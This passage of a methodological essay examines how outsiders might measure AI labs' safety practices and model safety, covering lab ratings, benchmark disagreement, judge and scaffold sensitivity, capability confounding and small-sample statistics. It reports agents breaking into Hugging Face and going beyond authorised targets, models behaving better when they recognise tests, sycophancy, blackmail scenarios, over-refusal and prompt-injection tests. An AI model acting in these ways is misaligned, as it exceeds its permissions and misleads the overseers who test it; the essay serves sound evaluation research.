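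The biggest difficulty is disclosure. The Future of Life Institute writes that because companies control most of the evidence, it is "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey, and answering it is one of the indicators. xAI scored 1.17 in the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). It did not return the 2026 survey, and its score fell to 0.65. The reviewers had other complaints about xAI, including a lack of evidence that it has a meaningful safety team, so its conduct may well have got worse. But a lab that stopped answering the survey and changed nothing else would also have lost marks.

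The institute acknowledges that its reviewers bring their own views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of them share significant concerns about advanced AI. It also quotes Mistral objecting that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can build in the safety controls they need. If Mistral is right, its grade partly reflects its business model.

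The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades themselves for studying the effects of safety practices. The institute publishes its grading sheets and the full survey answers. For example, in the 2026 survey it asked whether each outside evaluator had financial or governance ties to the company, so outsiders can record independent testing separately from testing by a business partner.

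### Documents, disclosure and conduct

Other ratings are narrower, and their authors are clearer about what they grade. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave 780 scores to twelve companies' safety frameworks and published a quotation and a reason for each. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, and the median company 18%. As the authors say, these are grades for documents. A lab that set its danger thresholds far too high could still score well for having thresholds. The grades also become outdated, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had graded. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Readers can check the quotations, but a scorer with no connection to G42 would have been better.

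*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades 13 companies on disclosure, using 100 indicators, many of them about training data, computing power and how people use the companies' models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company gets a point for revealing what it does, whether or not the practice is good. For example, AI21 Labs published the energy it used in training in 2024 but not in 2025, which can lower its score even if its energy use stayed the same.

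These scores also depend on how thoroughly people search for information. The average rose by 9.71 points after companies saw their first scores and responded. For the six companies that did not submit their own reports, an AI agent found information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but part of the fall comes from changes to the indicators. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. To compare labs over time, an outsider has to rescore earlier years with the new indicators or keep using the old ones.

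Wang and colleagues came closest to grading conduct, though they graded only what companies had documented. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four. A high score does not show that the promises changed anything, because a company may have done the same things before it promised them. The paper also gives two different averages for protecting model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The second can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got more than 66.7%, so the average can't be above 21%.

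Four labs appear in all four ratings:

| Rating | What it mainly grades | Order of the four labs |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A mixture of conduct, documents, disclosure and test results | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Stelling and colleagues | Published safety frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta |
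| Wang and colleagues | Publicly documented conduct | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |

The four lists show good agreement (Kendall's W is about 0.73), but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the gaps between labs are tiny. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator in the last row, and Meta leads Google DeepMind by one percentage point in the second. The ratings also aren't independent, because the Future of Life Institute took its safety framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI. All four reward a lab for publishing a lot. Ratings of the same company differ more outside this group. For example, IBM had the highest transparency score on record but met only 16 of the 30 White House indicators.

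### When policy and practice differ

xAI's handling of Grok 4 is the clearest case of a lab not doing what its document said, and Meta provides another. The Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but noted that the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A scorer who reads only the policy would give Meta credit for a protection that its staff may not feel they have.

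Stelling and colleagues point out that a lab can also score worse than its conduct deserves if its internal practices are strong but its documents are sparse. These errors probably aren't random across labs, so they would do more than add noise. A lab with a large policy department will write better documents than one with a small department, whatever its engineers do, and a lab that expects outsiders to grade it has a reason to promise things. The recorded practice would then partly measure size, money or concern for reputation, all possible confounders.

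What graders know about a company can also bias their grades. The institute's reviewers knew which company they were grading and saw benchmark results and news of harmful incidents, so the halo effect may have influenced their grades. Scorers could reduce this bias by grading each practice before the next model's results come out. They could also black out company names in documents, although many readers would recognise the better-known frameworks from their wording.

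### What noise does to an estimate

Random errors weaken estimates of what a practice does, as they did with the management scores. If a score's reliability is the share of its variation that is not error, then for a graded practice:

observed slope = true slope × reliability

Suppose each extra grade of data filtering raises a model's safety score by 4 points. If the filtering grades have a reliability of 0.5, a regression will show an increase of about 2 points. An analyst who knows the reliability can divide by it to recover the 4, but this also doubles the margin of error. An estimate of 2 ± 3 becomes 4 ± 6, which is no more convincing. A second independent scorer helps, because averaging the two grades raises the reliability to 0.67 and the expected slope to about 2.7.

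For a yes-or-no practice, if 80% of the recorded adopters really follow it and so do 20% of the recorded non-adopters, a true difference of 4 points between labs that follow it and labs that don't appears as 4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.4 points.

A reliability of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. Wang and colleagues' two scorers at first agreed on 75.6% of their 480 judgements. Since companies met roughly half of the indicators, two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time, and correcting for this leaves an agreement of about 0.5. Wan and colleagues' scorers agreed on 89.4%, or roughly 0.75 after the same correction. In both studies the scorers then settled their disagreements by discussion, and a total over many indicators is less noisy than any one of them, but a study of a single practice can't use the total. Agreement between scorers also doesn't rule out shared errors,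 since a misleading lab document will mislead even two careful readers.

Noise is a bigger problem when labs that adopt one practice also tend to adopt others. In the 2026 AI Safety Index, companies' grades in any two domains correlate at between 0.85 and 0.97, excluding the domain with the benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.9, separating the effects of two practices takes about five times as many labs as it would if the practices were unrelated, and the Index covers only nine.

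Measurement error can also make the wrong practice look effective. Suppose that data filtering raises safety by 4 points per grade and that a good whistleblowing policy has no effect on it. The two correlate at 0.9, and labs vary equally on both. Anyone can read the policy, so its score is exact, but filtering is mostly hidden, and its score has a reliability of 0.5. In a regression that includes both scores, the estimated effect will be about 0.6 points per grade for filtering and about 3 for the whistleblowing policy. Adding more labs would not fix this, because the whistleblowing score tracks a lab's actual filtering more closely than the filtering score does.

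Some of the bundling may come from the graders rather than the labs. Stelling and colleagues scored each criterion separately against quoted text, and their four sets of scores correlate less than the Index's, between 0.38 and 0.91. xAI, for instance, scored 22% for identifying risks but only 5% for treating them. The comparison is rough because the two ratings cover different companies and the Index includes several with very little to grade. Still, it is a reason to score practices one at a time, preferably with different scorers for different practices.

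### Asking the people who work there

Documents can't show whether a lab followed a rule when it mattered. The World Management Survey got closer to daily practice with blind interviews, and researchers could adapt its method to labs. They would pick a few narrow practices and interview several people at each lab separately, such as a safety researcher, an engineer who worked on the release and a product manager. They would ask what happened the last time a test gave a worrying result, who saw it and whether the release date moved, rather than asking about principles. Someone else would remove the names of labs, models and policies from the transcripts, and coders who had not seen the safety results would score them. The coders would then guess which lab each transcript came from. With nine labs, random guesses would be right about one time in nine. If the coders are right half the time,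 the blinding has failed, and the researchers should report that.

Interviewing two people about the same release would also help measure how reliable their answers are. If the engineer says that nobody could have delayed it and the safety researcher says that the safety team could have, the team's authority may exist only on paper.

The main obstacle is getting companies to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that refused said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. Companies that agree to interviews will probably be those with more safety work to show, and they may offer a trained spokesperson instead of an engineer. Lawyers also have a new reason to be cautious, because a California law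 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, and an honest account of a skipped test could become evidence of a violation.

A staff survey needs less cooperation from management and could reach people whom a lab would not put forward. Researchers should ask what respondents saw, for example whether they know of a test that the lab shortened to meet a deadline, because questions about "safety culture" would invite the halo effect. In a team of eight, a manager may be able to guess who gave the one critical answer, so researchers would have to pool answers from several small teams and would lose detail.

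Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, and they may be the only people willing to say when a practice stopped. But those who left in protest are more likely to talk than those who left for a better salary, and some have signed agreements not to criticise the company. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. A journalist or auditor can reduce these problems by asking several former employees about the same release and looking for a dated document that supports their accounts. If two people from different teams independently remember the same cancelled test, their accounts are much better evidence of what the lab did than a published policy that promised the test.

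## Measuring how safe the models are

An analyst who knows which labs used a practice still needs to know how safe the labs' models are. The usual measure is a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests that a model helped with. This percentage depends on the test questions, who graded the answers and how strict the graders were. Errors in it are most misleading when they differ between labs, because an outsider can then mistake them for the effect of a practice.

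### How a test produces a score

A typical test starts with a set of prompts, such as a few hundred requests for help with fraud, violence or hacking. The tester sends them to the model directly or through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, breaks its task into steps or passes work between several copies of it. A second AI model, the judge, grades each answer using a rubric, a written rule for what counts as harmful. If the rubric uses a scale rather than a yes or no, the tester must also pick a threshold, such as counting 4 and 5 out of 5 as unsafe.

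Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much these choices matter. They took five safety benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies, and split each into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the judge, rubric and scale together. Then they ran every set of prompts with every scorer, 25 combinations in all, on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers marked that same answer, so any difference between scorers came from the marking. These are the results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

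| Scorer | What it looks for in an unsafe answer | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | No refusal, and specific, convincing content | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A grade of 4 or 5 out of 5 for breaking policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

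The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marks almost any reply as unsafe, so it can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, and the model ranking excludes it.

They summarised the disagreement with the standard deviation, which measures how far a set of numbers typically lies from its average. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when they changed only the scorer and 9.9 points when they changed only the prompts. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models. They call this comparison suggestive rather than conclusive because the sample is small.

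The ranking changed mostly in the middle. Gemma-2 stayed among the safest three models under every combination, and two models altered to stop them refusing stayed among the worst four. One model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places. The leading labs all train their models to refuse harmful requests, so their models probably differ less than these 13 do. A ranking of them is therefore likely to be about as unstable as the middle of this one.

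Even the phrasing of the judge's instructions can change how safe a model appears. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm and had one judge model use each set to grade six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Differences in surface wording alone changed that share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

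The instructions shifted some models' scores more than others, which changed how the models compared. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, so the gap between it and DeepSeek V3 was about 10 points with one set of instructions and 32 with another. Copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test, caused most of the movement, plausibly because judges can differ over whether a paraphrase infringes copyright. The rate for requests about chemical and biological weapons varied by only 4.3 points, although that is still large relative to their average of 5.5%. Zhang had no human ratings to compare with, so the study can't show which instructions were right.

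The scaffold can change a score too. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, scoring 60,112 answers in total. Two of the scaffolds barely changed the average score. The third, which split each question into parts for separate copies of the model and often dropped the multiple-choice options, lowered it by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with this scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

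Gringras also gave models the same questions with and without answer options, which changed safety scores by about 5 points on a test of social bias and 20 on a test of sycophancy. Some of the difference may come from the marking, since software extracted the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge marked the open ones. In a further check, searching for typical refusal phrases instead of using a judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

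### Whether different tests agree

Averaging several benchmarks would solve much of this problem if they all measured the same underlying safety with some random error. To check how far they do, Gringras estimated a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variation in models' combined scores that reflects stable differences between the models rather than the particular tests used. The estimate was 0.251 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.879). With only six models and four benchmarks, it is too imprecise to show whether a combined score would be useless or very good for ranking these models.

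*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compares 12 agent models on four benchmarks, and its results give more reason to doubt that benchmarks show which models are safer. The four rankings agreed no better than random rankings would. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.10. Four random rankings would have an average W of 0.25, and would reach at least 0.10 about 94% of the time.

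Part of the disagreement between benchmarks is noise. On one benchmark, 10 of the 11 models with complete results scored zero, so it hardly ranked them. Another used 50 samples per model, and the differences between most of its scores are well within the margin of error. But some of the reversals are too large to be noise. Under pressure to hit a target, Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules in 12% of runs, the lowest rate of any model. Yet it had a 100% attack success rate in AgentDojo, a test that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. Grok 4.20 had the best AgentDojo result, at 40%, but the worst results for carrying out harmful tasks and for breaking rules under pressure.

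A practice that reduces one of these failings may not reduce the others. If a lab trains its agents to ignore instructions in web pages, they should do better on AgentDojo, but there is little reason to expect them to become more honest about sales targets. An average over all four tests would therefore understate the training's effect on the failing it targets.

Category names are also a poor guide to which tests measure the same thing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared model rankings using rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. They checked whether rankings for the same harm on two benchmarks correlated more strongly than rankings for different harms on one benchmark. For fraud they did, narrowly, at 0.84 against 0.81. For privacy, the correlation was only 0.29 between benchmarks, against 0.69 within one, so a model's privacy rank depended more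 on which benchmark was used than on anything the benchmarks had in common. Scorers disagreed most on ambiguous prompts, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some penalised any substantial explanation, and others penalised only usable instructions.

Any average across harms also has to weight them, and most benchmarks do this by default, through the number of prompts they include for each. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which don't measure how severe a failure is. They suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often people make it. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold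 difference. In a collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content were over 100 times as common. By this formula, unrefused requests for sexual content would make up about 9 in 1,000 queries, against 1 in 100,000 for self-harm. (The paper's table gives 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula.) Risk also depends on severity, however. Requests for help with a biological weapon are rare, but one good answer could do more harm than thousands of sexual stories.

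### When a more capable model looks safer

Some safety scores rise because a model is more capable in general, not because anyone made it safer. This problem is called capability confounding. To look for it, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the results on a common scale and combined them into a capability score, a weighted sum chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71% of that variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and models' scores on each safety benchmark.

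The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises wrongdoing, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Both are about as strong as the correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure the same thing. For avoiding sycophancy, the correlation was −0.67, which means that more capable models tended to flatter their users more. The authors call presenting gains in capability as gains in safety "safetywashing".

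Suppose rich labs build more capable models and are also more likely to hire outside testers. In data like these, outside testing would appear to make models more truthful and more sycophantic, even if it affected neither trait. The figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, so an analyst would have to recalculate them for current models.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar check on benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, gives a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each is safe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

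F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

Five of the 21 real models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy is a better measure. It averages the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records that a model classifies correctly, so the always-unsafe program scores only 0.5. But balanced accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so it partly measures capability.

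The audit also shows how small samples can mislead. Across seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Correlations of that size between a practice and safety across seven labs should therefore appear fairly often even when the practice has no effect.

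To adjust for capability, the authors converted all scores to ranks, removed the part of each that knowledge tests could predict, and correlated what remained. AgentHarm then had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of whether models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so the correlation is reassuring about that behaviour but not about safety in general. Adjusting for capability can also raise a model's safety ranking. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44), so an unadjusted comparison would be unfair to the labs with the most capable models.

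Adjusting for capability can also remove part of a safety practice's real effect if the practice works partly by changing capability. For example, filtering biology papers out of the training data may lower a model's scores on general science tests, and an analyst who holds those scores fixed will remove some of the filter's effect. Mathematics or coding scores would be a better measure of capability here.

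### Distortions that differ between labs

A strict judge or an odd set of prompts affects every lab's models, though not always equally. Three other distortions depend on what each lab does, so they are harder to distinguish from the effect of a safety practice.

The first is training towards known tests. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed cover only risks their designers had defined in advance, usually with fixed prompts. Labs can read these prompts and train a model on them or on close imitations. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* experiments, training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

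A lab's own tests raise the same question. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on the test, but how much it means for other situations depends on how closely the model's training resembled the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and how one of them related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders need this information for every lab, because otherwise the lab that trains most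 narrowly for its tests will seem to have the best practices.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can also be mistaken for safety. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. Suppose Lab A's model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while Lab B's refuses 95% and 5%. Lab A's model scores 3 points higher on the harmful requests. If the test also includes an equal number of harmless requests, Lab A's model responds correctly 84% of the time and Lab B's 95%.

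Labs can adjust how readily their models refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November 2026 system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks. The change may well have been sensible, but a test of harmful requests alone would not show whether it also made the models refuse more harmless ones. Most agent-safety benchmarks have this limitation. Of the 40 that *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* lists, 24 measure only safety and one explicitly measures over-refusal.

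An improvement in both rates is more informative than an improvement in one, because a model can't achieve it just by refusing more. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. But tests of over-refusal vary as much as other tests do. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study in which the same model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% depending on the benchmark.

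Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the hardest of these distortions to correct. In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and during one it told the researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to a system card summary that Mowshowitz discusses.

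If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will be too good. In the simplest case, where it always behaves well in tests that it recognises:

measured rate of bad behaviour = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose two models each misbehave 10% of the time in real use, but never when they recognise that they are being tested. If the first recognises 40% of tests and the second recognises 10%, their measured rates will be 6% and 9%. An outsider would see a difference of 3 points and might credit it to whatever the first lab does differently. That practice could even cause the distortion, because a lab that trains its model on thousands of artificial safety scenarios may partly be teaching it to recognise them.

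The two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That would follow if models behave better when they know they are being tested, but outsiders can't tell from the scores alone whether these models do. They also can't simply subtract the effect, because the published rates of test awareness mostly depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The rates also come from different tests and settings, so Apollo's 41.1% is not comparable with a figure from another lab. OpenAI warns in its revised system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable, and tells readers to consider the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

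### Choosing what to measure

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether filtering virology papers out of training data makes models safer. The following steps would avoid most of the problems above, but not evaluation awareness.

1. Before looking at any scores, write down which behaviour the practice should change. Here it is giving detailed help with dangerous viruses. An analyst who instead tries ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one. Publishing the plan makes later changes visible. Gringras did this, and then realised that the questions in the plan's sycophancy test actually measured factual recall. The study added a proper sycophancy test in a public addendum and kept the old questions as a control.

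2. Choose at least two benchmarks for that behaviour, with different prompts and scorers, and read the prompts. A test named "biosecurity" may turn out to be mostly about laboratory rules. It helps to include both ordinary requests and jailbreaks. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models had good or very good safety ratings in normal use on a benchmark called AILuminate, but every model tested did worse under attack.

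3. Run all the models with one protocol: the same interface, scaffold, judge, instructions and threshold. Stanford HAI notes that labs report plenty of capability results but few on safety and related topics, so an outsider will often have to run the tests anyway. Then repeat the marking with a second judge and have people mark a sample of the answers. If the difference between labs disappears with the second judge, it was not solid enough to explain. The number of prompts matters too. For two models that are each unsafe about 10% of the time, 50 prompts give a difference with a standard error of 6 points. Getting that down to 1 point takes about 1,800 prompts per model.

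4. Measure capability with tests that the practice should not affect, such as mathematics, and report the comparison both with and without the adjustment. If the two results differ a lot, readers should know that the conclusion depends on it.

5. Add harmless requests from the same subject, such as questions about how vaccines work or why some viruses spread in winter. Filtering might make a model worse at these, which is a cost worth knowing about. If the model knows the answers but refuses to give them, its refusals rather than the filter may explain its good score on the dangerous questions.

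6. Write some private prompts and compare the results with those on public ones. New prompts may simply be harder, in which case every lab's score will fall. If one lab's score falls much further than the others, that lab may have trained towards the public test. Private prompts don't stay private for long, because a lab can keep whatever a tester sends to its servers. For a study that will last several years, it is best to write a large pool at the start and draw a new random sample from it each time, so that the prompts are fresh but their average difficulty stays about the same.

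## Comparing labs with one another

With a record of what labs do and scores for their models, an analyst can check whether labs with better practices have safer models. The July 2026 AI Safety Index contains both kinds of data. In this example, the practice is having a good plan for severe risks, measured by the Index's Safety Frameworks grade, which expert reviewers based mainly on labs' published documents. The outcomes are the four benchmark averages that the Future of Life Institute lists for each company's leading model. Meta has a grade but no benchmark scores, which leaves eight labs.

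| Lab | Safety Frameworks grade | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | HELM Safety | CAIS (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 57.7 |
| xAI | D | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 60.2 |
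| Mistral | F | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 69.3 |
| **Rank correlation with grade** | | **0.32** | **0.58** | **0.67** | **0.84** |
| **The same without Mistral** | | **0.03** | **0.39** | **0.51** | **0.77** |

AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse. TrustLLM covers six qualities, including truthfulness, fairness and privacy. HELM Safety averages five tests. The CAIS column averages six tests from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, including one that measures whether a model lies under pressure.

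To get the correlations, rank the labs from 1 (worst) to 8 (best) in each column. Tied labs share the average of their places, so DeepSeek and Mistral both get 1.5 for their F. In the CAIS column the lowest number gets rank 8, so that a positive correlation always means that labs with better frameworks have safer models. Then subtract the average rank, 4.5, from each lab's two ranks and multiply the results. For CAIS, these products add up to 35, while the squared differences add up to 41 for the grades and 42 for the scores:

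correlation = 35 ÷ √(41 × 42) ≈ 0.84

All four correlations are positive, but only the CAIS result is stronger than about 0.74. If grades and scores were unrelated, eight labs would produce a correlation that strong, in one direction or the other, roughly 5% of the time. Testing four benchmarks also raises the odds that at least one exceeds that threshold by chance. The correlation depends heavily on the choice of benchmark, as one would expect from how poorly safety benchmarks agree.

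Mistral comes last on all four benchmarks and joint last on frameworks. Without it, the AIR-Bench correlation practically disappears, so the AIR-Bench column contains almost no evidence about frameworks beyond Mistral's poor results on both.

### Traps in the data

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, a test of social bias that is one of the five parts of HELM Safety. Its published HELM Safety average of 0.87 seems to exclude that zero, since it matches the average of the other four parts. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70. Excluding it may have been sensible, because the model probably gave its answers in the wrong format. The scoring requires an exact match, guessing among BBQ's three possible answers would score about 0.33, and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96 in the tables of the Future of Life Institute (2025).

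But Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also worse than guessing, and it counts towards Mistral's average. Treating the labs alike lowers the correlation between framework grades and HELM Safety from 0.67 to 0.48 if Gemini's zero is included, or to 0.45 if BBQ is excluded for every lab.

The CAIS column has a similar problem. Alibaba has no result for Agent Red Teaming, a test of whether attackers can misuse an AI agent, so its average covers five tests instead of six. Most labs did badly on that test, so leaving it out probably inflates Alibaba's average. Dropping the test for all eight labs lowers the correlation from 0.84 to 0.70, below the 0.74 mark that only this column had passed.

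On AIR-Bench, Gemini's average of 0.77 is lower than its score in each of the four categories, which range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Replacing the reported average with the mean of the four category scores, 0.83, raises the correlation from 0.32 to 0.44. Corrections can raise or lower the correlation, so an analyst should make them before calculating it, when it isn't yet clear which ones would strengthen the result.

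Using the overall grade would be a worse mistake, because it includes the benchmarks. It has a correlation of 0.59 with AIR-Bench, while the average of the other five domains has a correlation of about 0.3.

The model versions also differ between tables. The benchmark results are for Grok 4.3, GLM 5.1 and a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, while other tables in the Index describe Grok 4.2, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max. This matters a lot for a practice such as outside testing before release, which a lab may have arranged for one version and not the next, but little for a framework that covers all of a lab's models.

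Finally, the scores can change a lot within months. In November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected AIR-Bench results for its previous edition, xAI's model scored 0.40 and DeepSeek's 0.48. By the end of May 2026, their newer models scored 0.77 and 0.78. Z.ai went from 0.55 to 0.94, though the earlier figure was for a smaller model. For the seven labs with scores on both dates, the July 2026 framework grades have a correlation of 0.65 with the older scores and 0.03 with the newer ones, so someone who made this comparison half a year earlier could have reached the opposite conclusion about the same frameworks.

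### Eight labs, however many models

Even perfect data would leave the problem that there are only eight labs. Four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) have published a safety framework, and the other four have not. As with the lottery among the Indian textile firms, the number of possible groups limits how strong the evidence can be. There are 70 ways to choose four labs from eight, so if publishing a framework had no effect and chance had picked the publishers, they would still take the top four places on a benchmark one time in 70. The limit depends on how many labs have adopted the practice:

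| Labs with the practice, out of eight | Ways to choose them | Smallest possible chance of a fluke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| 2 | 28 | 1/28 (3.6%) |
| 3 | 56 | 1/56 (1.8%) |
| 4 | 70 | 1/70 (1.4%) |

These limits are one-sided, so they assume the analyst predicted in advance that the adopters would be safer. If the analyst would have reported a gap in either direction, the last limit doubles to 1/35.

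On the CAIS tests, where lower is safer, the four publishers average 45.5 and the others 60.1. Only three of the 70 possible groups of four labs, including the publishers, average that low, so a gap this large would arise by chance 4.3% of the time. On AIR-Bench, where higher is safer, the publishers average 0.83 and the others 0.75, but 28 of the 70 groups average at least as high as the publishers. Without Mistral, the remaining non-publishers average 0.86, which is higher than the publishers' average.

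A practice that only one lab follows can't pass this test. Anthropic, for example, is the only company in the Index that publishes both its system prompt and a specification of how its models should behave. It also has the best CAIS average, but it would come first by chance one time in eight.

This kind of calculation is a permutation test. Andreas Hagemann developed a version for comparing a few large groups, and reports in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) that it performs well with as few as three groups on each side. All such tests favor the practice in one way, because they assume that adopters were chosen at random, when labs actually choose for themselves. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of methods in economics, recommends them as a benchmark for that reason. A result that could easily arise by chance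 even under random assignment is weak evidence under any realistic assumption. The AIR-Bench gap fails this test, while the CAIS gap narrowly passes.

Ordinary regression software can hide the problem. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data in which a treatment had no effect and applied a common test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With one treated unit and 100 untreated ones, the false alarm rate was 84%, and with five treated units it was still 15%. The regression fits a single treated unit exactly, leaving no error there to measure, so the software reports the estimate as very precise. The problem is just as bad with many treated units and few untreated ones, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to analysing grouped data.

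It is tempting to solve this by testing more models. Eight labs might easily offer 40 models between them, and 40 sounds like a respectable sample. But a framework applies to the whole lab, so testing ten more OpenAI models measures OpenAI better without adding another lab that has a framework. Suppose that lab averages differ by a standard deviation of 8 points for reasons unrelated to the practice, and that models from the same lab differ by 8 points as well. With four adopters, four non-adopters and *m* models from each lab:

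standard error of the gap = √[(8² + 8²/*m*) × (1/4 + 1/4)]

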